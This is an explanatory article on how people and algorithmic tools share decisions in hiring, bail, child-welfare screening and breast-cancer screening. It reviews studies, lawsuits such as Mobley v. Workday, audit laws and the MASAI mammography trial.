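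Most of the bias came from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to bonuses. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice. On the whole, the fourth group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

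The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. But they did find that two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, whereas a man's and a woman's did not. Averaging predictions reduces error more when the mistakes differ. If two predictions are each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by about 7 when their errors are unrelated, but by about 9.5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging men's and women's predictions therefore improved accuracy, although neither sex was better on its own. Mixed groups of doctors and AI systems can benefit in a similar way.

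The make-up of a team may still matter. The engineers in the experiment worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the engineers couldn't challenge one another's ideas. Only about 5 percent of them were Black or Latino, too few to say much about those groups. The researchers had also chosen what to predict, and a diverse team might have the most influence on that choice, for example by questioning whether to look for applicants who resemble current staff. But the experiment does show that an employer who hires a more diverse team and gives it the same flawed records should not expect the bias to disappear.

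### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

A diverse group of recruiters could in principle catch the software's mistakes, but only if they disagree with it. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The main candidates were equally qualified men of different races, and the researchers controlled how strongly the recommendations favoured one race.

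Without recommendations, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a biased system made recommendations, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on bias in language models. It made little difference which race the system favoured, so participants were apparently not just acting on prejudices they already had. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced the effect by 13 percent.

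The participants were not recruiters with their own jobs at stake, and the experiment did not compare varied panels with uniform ones. But it does suggest that five reviewers with different backgrounds may contribute one opinion, rather than five independent ones, if they all begin with the same list. An employer who wants the benefit of variety should have reviewers record their choices before they see the recommendation. This does not help applicants whom the software removed before any reviewer saw them.

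### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over software that screens out job applicants is against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's personnel software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*.

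American discrimination law mainly addresses employers, so the first dispute was whether Mobley could sue a software developer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that the judge had again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

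On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse the wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its argument. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

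Workday is arguing, in effect, that its customers are not a monoculture. If that is true, an applicant rejected by one employer had a better chance with others than in a monoculture, but that variety also makes it harder for applicants to sue together. Most could not afford to sue alone, and few know which feature, if any, scored them.

### Europe's joint investigation

European applicants can ask a data protection authority to investigate an employer's use of hiring software. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, chose automated recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. National authorities will decide in the coming weeks whether to take part. Those that do will examine how employers using automated screening tools respect applicants' right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and their related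 right of access to information.

A recruiter who reads only the applications that the software recommends plays no part in rejecting the others, however carefully she chooses among those she reads. If data protection authorities take that view, many employers will need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR or a real review of rejected applicants. Courts faced a similar question when Uber's software suspended drivers. However, a recruiter's involvement doesn't make a model fair, so an employer could comply with Article 22 while its software still favoured one group.

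### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. Federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to change anything.

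Few employers have published audit results. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide the law doesn't apply, since a published ratio of 0.6 would help anyone who wanted to sue. Mills gives the penalty as up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

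Even an honest audit can miss discrimination if it combines different positions. When Bommasani and colleagues put all the pymetrics applications together, the software had recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. When they examined each position separately, they found ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in about 82 of 772 positions, after allowing for chance. These positions had received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. As the researchers point out, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could pass if the auditor combined the two jobs. The city's guidance seems to let vendors combine data from several employers in this way.

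The audits also leave out age. Yet the language models in the 2026 test were most alike in marking down older applicants, and age is the basis of the largest group claim against Workday. Because each audit covers only one tool, it can't show when many tools reject the same people.

Mandatory audits are still worth having, because applicants cannot calculate a selection rate from their own rejection. But to make them useful, a city would need to change most of the details. It should require every employer that uses screening software to file a report, even if only to explain why the law does not apply, and it should require separate figures for each position and for age. Vendors should have to give a regulator, or researchers the regulator approves, records that follow applicants across employers, since no single employer has them. A ratio below 0.8 should lead to an investigation rather than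 an automatic penalty, which a vendor could avoid by adjusting the selection rates without making the tool any better at finding good workers.

Selection rates don't show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Employers could learn this by having recruiters consider a random sample of the people their software rejects. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies of homogenisation, favours random selection because it spreads opportunities more widely. If each of the five employers with a shared model sent a random tenth of its rejected applicants to recruiters, the share of applicants no recruiter considered would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent.

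## Bail judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule an algorithm

American bail judges and child-welfare screeners see every case, usually with a risk score or recommendation attached, so they can overrule the software, unlike recruiters who see only the applicants their software recommends. They often do overrule it, and researchers have used these decisions to study whether people correct the software's mistakes or add their own.

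### When an override helps

Suppose software answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. A reviewer overrides 20 of the 100 answers, correcting 8 errors and changing 12 right answers to wrong ones. The number of correct answers falls to 90 + 8 − 12 = 86.

This reviewer found errors at four times the rate expected by chance. Someone who overrode 20 cases at random would on average fix 2 errors and spoil 18 right answers, leaving 74 right. The reviewer still lowered accuracy, because overrides in yes-or-no cases raise it only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. With only 10 errors to find, no reviewer could have raised accuracy with 20 overrides, since even one who caught all 10 would have spoiled 10 right answers. More accurate software leaves fewer errors to fix, so fewer overrides are worth making.

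However, accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose the 8 fixed errors were children in danger whom the software would have left alone, and the 12 new errors were needless visits to families. The overrides then did more good than harm if missing a child in danger is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless visit, and most people would say it is far worse.

### The selective labels problem

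To do this calculation for a real court, researchers need to know which decisions were right. They cannot know this for detained defendants, because nobody sees what those people would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decisions determine which outcomes get recorded.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15 percent) miss a hearing or commit a new offence. The software would also have released 80 people, 70 of them the same and 10 whom the judge detained. Outcomes are known only for the 70, of whom 9 missed a hearing or committed a new offence. The software's failure rate would be 9 in 80 (11 percent) if none of the other 10 had failed in these ways, and 19 in 80 (24 percent) if all of them had. The judge's 15 percent falls within that range, so the records don't show whether the software would have done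 better than the judge.

Detained people may not have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) also describe an "omitted payoff" problem, in which a judge may be pursuing aims that the score ignores. For example, a judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may have predicted the risk accurately but wanted to punish a serious crime. Bail is easier to study than sentencing in this respect because some American laws require bail judges to consider little except whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble.

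### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city with a law of this kind. Their records cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release, 54 percent of those to detain, and 18 percent overall.

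The researchers got around the selective labels problem by using the way the court assigned cases. Within each shift, cases reached judges more or less at random, so the judges dealt with similar people, but some released many more of them than others. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers compared each judge's release rate with the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the researchers only had to extend the trend slightly, to a release rate of 100 percent, to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They repeated this for other scores and could then compare each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, which avoided penalizing judges just for being lenient.

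On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the software and 10 percent did better. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just guarding against more serious misconduct. Without the random assignment, the same records would have been consistent with any share of judges from 0 to 98 percent doing worse.

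Some of the study's more surprising estimates are less certain. The researchers estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than a random draw, but the margin of error is about 28 points either way. They also estimate that releasing everybody would have led to misconduct in 14.7 percent of cases, compared with 15.9 percent among the people the judges released. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, this would mean that only about 9 percent of the detained would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7 percent could be wrong by about 2 points, and at the upper end of that range the detained would have been more dangerous than the released.

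### A trial in Dane County

Angelova and her colleagues studied no judges who worked without the software, so they could not test whether seeing a score helps. Researchers tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the choice was between cash bail, where the arrested person must deposit money, and a signature bond, a signed promise to return.

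Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. If it ended in an odd digit, they did not. The first year produced 1,891 cases, with these results for new crime:

| | Judge without the scores (943 cases) | Judge with the scores (948 cases) |
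|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Nobody knows which of the people given cash bail would have offended on a signature bond. But the two groups should contain the same share of such people, because the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with crime. If the judge with the scores gave signature bonds to more people who did not offend, that judge must have imposed needless cash bail on fewer. The same reasoning applies to people who offended. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in error rates without being able to measure either rate.

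In the first two rows combined, the judge's accuracy was less than 2 points higher with the scores. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes. The margin of error on these raw counts is roughly 7 points either way, so the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

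Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. No group in the trial was treated this way, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits for the error rates. The limits still showed that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did, particularly people who were not white. Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

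### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the software, but the Dane County judge did better than the PSA. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers made the comparison. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and software at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 percent. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often if officials set its threshold too low.

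A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, supports this explanation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from it. The judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release without bail, judges imposed cash bail on about 80 percent when they did not see the PSA and about 72 percent when they did. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, so whether the PSA looks harsh or lenient depends on the local formula and the local judges.

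The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. The Dane County results come from a single judge, who may have been among the skilled 10 percent.

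Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find little sign that judges follow the software blindly, since judges often ignore it.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges do sometimes respond to software, and Kentucky's experience suggests that blame is one reason. The state's judges already received a risk level for each defendant, based on twelve questions worth up to 24 points. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk (13 points or fewer), without changing how risk was calculated.

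In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. Lenient decisions rose by about 40 percent for those just below. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously used in only about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a relative rise of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself. At that rate, a judge who had released 20 of 100 such defendants without money bail would now release 26 to 28.

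The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences judges would face for a mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can identify a detained person who would have returned to court. After June 2011, a judge could share the blame with the legislature. Albright's study is good evidence that judges' decisions partly reflect their own exposure to criticism, though it does not show that more of their decisions were right. Judges also followed the new recommendations unevenly. In another version of the paper, Albright reports that the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores widened.

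### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child-welfare screeners decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 reports a year, according to an interview in the policy newsletter Statecraft. Its hotline workers have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The county uses it for reports that the law allows staff to dismiss.

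The early version gave each report a score from 1 to 20. When the score for predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who still wanted to dismiss the report needed a supervisor's approval.

For some time after the launch, the software miscalculated some scores because database queries returned zeros for values that were not zero. The model could, for instance, miss part of a family's history. The county discovered the fault and made it public. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

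This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes on the job. They probably caught them because they could open the records the software had misread and had also heard what the caller said. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch gross errors. It also doesn't show that workers would notice if the model gave too much weight to a correctly recorded fact, since nothing in the family's file would reveal that.

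### Racial gaps with and without the workers

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's workers had made the tool's decisions less unequal. Had the county investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, the rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points above the rate for white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The county then told the researchers that it used a different dataset, in which fewer children appeared under several identities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work on the new data. These are the shares of children selected for investigation:

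| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Every child rated high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Only children marked "mandatory" | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding survived, but the table shows that the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so the workers may have gone on deciding much as they always had. The comparison also depends on the threshold chosen for the tool. The tool was never used alone, so the researchers treated every high-risk label as a decision to investigate. That rule would have meant investigating 58 percent of all children, well above the workers' rate. If only the mandatory cases counted as decisions to investigate, the gap would shrink to 11.7 points, but the county would investigate far fewer children. Neither comparison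 holds the investigation rate constant, the kind of control Angelova and colleagues used for bail.

The new data reversed one result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0 percent of the time, and the workers using it 46.5 percent. In the second, the workers were right 50.4 percent of the time, and the tool alone 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these data could not show which was more accurate. The measure also has a more basic problem. A child usually enters foster care only after an investigation, so the decision to investigate helps cause the outcome used to judge whether that decision was right.

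The workers rejected the measure. In interviews, they told Cheng's team that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for information the tool lacked. They did not regard predicting removal within two years as their job. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging them by that standard to scoring a player at a game they are "not actually playing". Anna Kawakami and colleagues, who also interviewed the county's workers in 2022, found that organisational pressure and the workers' own knowledge of the case both affected how much they relied on the score.

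Families have little chance to take part in this debate. Associated Press reporting carried by the Pulitzer Center found that parents and their lawyers could not learn the scores, so they could not be sure what role the tool had played.

### Two field trials in child protection

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of a similar tool in another, unnamed American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20. They did not have to use it, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

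Grimon and Mills avoided Allegheny's circular measure by using hospital records, which include injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. These teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores.

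This result is odd if one thinks of the score as an instruction. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes teams took during their discussions. When teams had the score, their notes focused more on matters the tool did not cover, such as who lived in the home and whether things had recently changed. The researchers think the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, which left workers more attention for the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases.

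In the trial, teams with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable rise in harm to them. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income halved, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4 percent of the children were Black.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) ran a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. In this trial, supervisors who saw a score acted on it more directly. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. Scores helped in both trials, but the results differ on how people should use them, so copying either county's rules elsewhere is risky. Hospital admissions are also a stronger measure than reports, which could fall partly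 because fewer people were in a position to notice harm.

### What separates useful discretion from harmful discretion

Angelova and colleagues found that the 10 percent of judges who beat the software were no more experienced than the others and no more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges overrode the software about as often as the rest, at the same risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Their better results therefore probably came from how they used private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the software.

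Such facts can mislead as well as help, so giving reviewers more information does not guarantee better overrides. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

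A person may also know whether intervening would help. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes. Imai and colleagues, in the Utah paper, point out that it doesn't show whether cash bail would keep a defendant out of trouble, make no difference or make things worse. A screener who leaves a high-scoring family alone because a social worker already visits every week may still accept the score. This fits the results from the unnamed county, where outcomes improved without more investigations of high-scoring children.

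Lack of feedback may explain why experience did not help the judges. Judges never learn what the defendants they detained would have done if released, so they can repeat the same mistake for years. Participants in the earlier experiments on predicting reoffending did much worse once researchers stopped telling them whether their predictions were right. However, none of the bail studies varied feedback, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

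The evidence on incentives is stronger. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepared the reports could recommend overriding the software if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

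Workload probably matters too, but these studies cannot isolate its effect. The successful child-protection teams discussed cases in groups of five, while the bail judges worked alone and quickly, but the two groups also differed in almost every other way. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, which is a reason to test group review elsewhere.

### Recording reasons

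One common proposal is to make people write down why they overrode the software. In Virginia, pretrial officers who depart from the recommendation must already justify it to the court in writing. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system, most of them in Virginia, and found that officers could also change the recommendation without overriding it. For example, the state's tool scores defendants partly on whether they have a job, which officers are supposed to count only if it takes at least 20 hours a week. One officer argued that informal work should count, whether or not the person paid tax on it. Officers also suspected that some jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, reported that defendants had refused them. Judges could then hold the missing score against the defendant.

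A rule about reasons should therefore cover changes to the inputs and missing scores as well as formal overrides. It should also apply equally whether the decision is stricter or more lenient than the software advised. If judges had to explain only why they released someone against advice, the rule would add to the existing pressure to detain people. The most useful question on the form would be which fact the software did not have. A judge could answer that with "the victim has moved to another state" but not with "threat to the community".

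### Measuring overrides

Courts could also measure how each judge's overrides turn out and restrict those who do badly, but it would be hard to do this without punishing some judges for bad luck. The average judge in the bail study decided about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16 percent, luck alone can move such a judge's rate by about 3 points in either direction, which is more than the average shortfall of 2.4 points. Judges did differ in skill, since those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to determine how well any one judge performs.

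Measuring the reasons judges give for overruling the software would work better than ranking the judges. If 62 judges recorded their reasons, a court could pool all the cases in which a judge cited an out-of-state address as the reason for detention, and compare those defendants with similar ones whom other judges had released. This would show every judge which reasons are worth acting on. The court would have to assign cases to judges at random and measure an outcome that the decision itself does not create. For such an outcome, child-welfare agencies would need something like the hospital records.

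### Sending only some cases to people

A more radical proposal is to let software decide most cases and send people only those where they add something. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule of this kind in the Dane County data. They found that the judge should follow the PSA only when a defendant had high scores on everything. The guaranteed gain compared with always ignoring it was 0.4 percentage points. Showing the judge the PSA only in similarly extreme cases reduced errors by about 1 point. Grimon and Mills considered forcing teams to investigate every child above a certain score, and concluded that this would probably do worse than letting the teams choose.

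The mid-Atlantic results are more favourable to automation, at least on accuracy, but they don't show which cases to hand over. Good and bad judges overrode the software at the same scores, so a rule based on the score cannot separate good overrides from bad ones. A better test would be whether somebody has relevant information that the software lacks, but a person must look at the file to find that out, which removes much of the saving.

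An agency could test any of these rules before adopting it, as Dane County tested the PSA, by applying the rule only to even-numbered cases. The trial would need to be several times larger than Dane County's to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points, so small counties would have to pool their cases.

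## Breast-cancer screening and the division of work between doctors and AI

A Swedish breast-screening programme has run a trial with more than 100,000 women, large enough to find out which cases software should pass to people. The software's score determined how many doctors looked at each scan, and doctors made every decision. Few American counties could run a trial large enough to answer the same question.

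### Double reading

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have one every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, read each scan. European guidelines recommend this double reading because a second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers found per 1,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. At that rate, second readers look at about 2,270 scans for each extra cancer, which takes about 45 hours at 50 scans an hour.

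Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and most of their screening work is confirming that normal scans are normal. The second opinion isn't always independent: in Skåne, where the trial took place, the second reader sees what the first one concluded. If a scan is hard to judge, two radiologists can meet and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Even two readers miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, tend to be aggressive. When researchers reviewed the earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 percent of these cases.

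### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 of them to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara 1.7.0 gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

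The radiologists saw the score. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the scan without marks and then looked at the areas the software had marked as suspicious. For the riskiest 1 percent of scans, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

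| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |

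With AI support, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per 1,000 women from 44 percent fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI support therefore passed the test narrowly, but the trial didn't prove that it prevents interval cancers.

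The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped, but some might never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, although about half of this increase was in high-grade cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm.

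Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a Barcelona radiologist on other limits of the trial. It took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers collected no data on ethnicity. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

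### Where the radiologists' time went

Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,690 women whose scans received a score:

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among low-scoring scans, but only about 17 minutes among the highest-scoring ones. An obvious next step is to let the software clear the low-scoring scans alone. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated this on 99,489 Norwegian scans. If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have had 70.8 percent less to read and would have missed 21 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. With a cut-off of 5 instead of 7, they would have had 55.4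 percent less to read and would have missed 15 cancers.

The doctors contributed much more on the scans with the highest risk scores. The software flagged 490 scans as extremely risky, and the radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have put another 301 women through worry and extra tests. A few of the 301 may have had a cancer that everyone missed, but the trial's unchanged false-alarm rate suggests that the doctors were filtering well.

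They also had information that the software lacked. Symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that let software clear these scans alone would need another way for a woman who mentions a lump to reach a doctor.

### When doctors see the software's answer

MASAI both divided the radiologists' attention according to risk and showed them the software's assessment. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a woman and a high score to make them more likely to, and they wanted to use this bias. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from each change, but other researchers have tested what happens when doctors are simply shown an AI's answer.

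Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI system's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers towards them but did not make the answers more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4 percent.

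The average hides the fact that radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and mistakenly treating its opinion as independent of their own, although both opinions came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 percent. The radiologist and the AI both detect the shadow, and each estimates 25 percent. If neither has other evidence, the right answer is still 25 percent. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9:9, or 50 percent. Even a radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, roughly what the researchers estimated, ends up at about 30 percent despite having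 no new evidence.

A perfect combination of doctor and AI would have beaten 86 percent of the radiologists, so doctors have something to add. But Agarwal and colleagues calculate that as long as doctors combine the evidence badly, a hospital should usually leave each case to either the doctor or the AI alone.

### Automation bias in the reading room

Doctors can also trust a machine too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 and 19.8 percent correctly. The AI was fake and was wrong far more often than a real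 product, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that even experts follow bad advice, but weak evidence of how often they do so at work.

Radiologists can also be misled when the AI gives no warning. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British screening radiologists read 60 scans with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent when they read the same cases unaided. This is worrying for any programme in which a single radiologist sees a low AI score before reading the scan.

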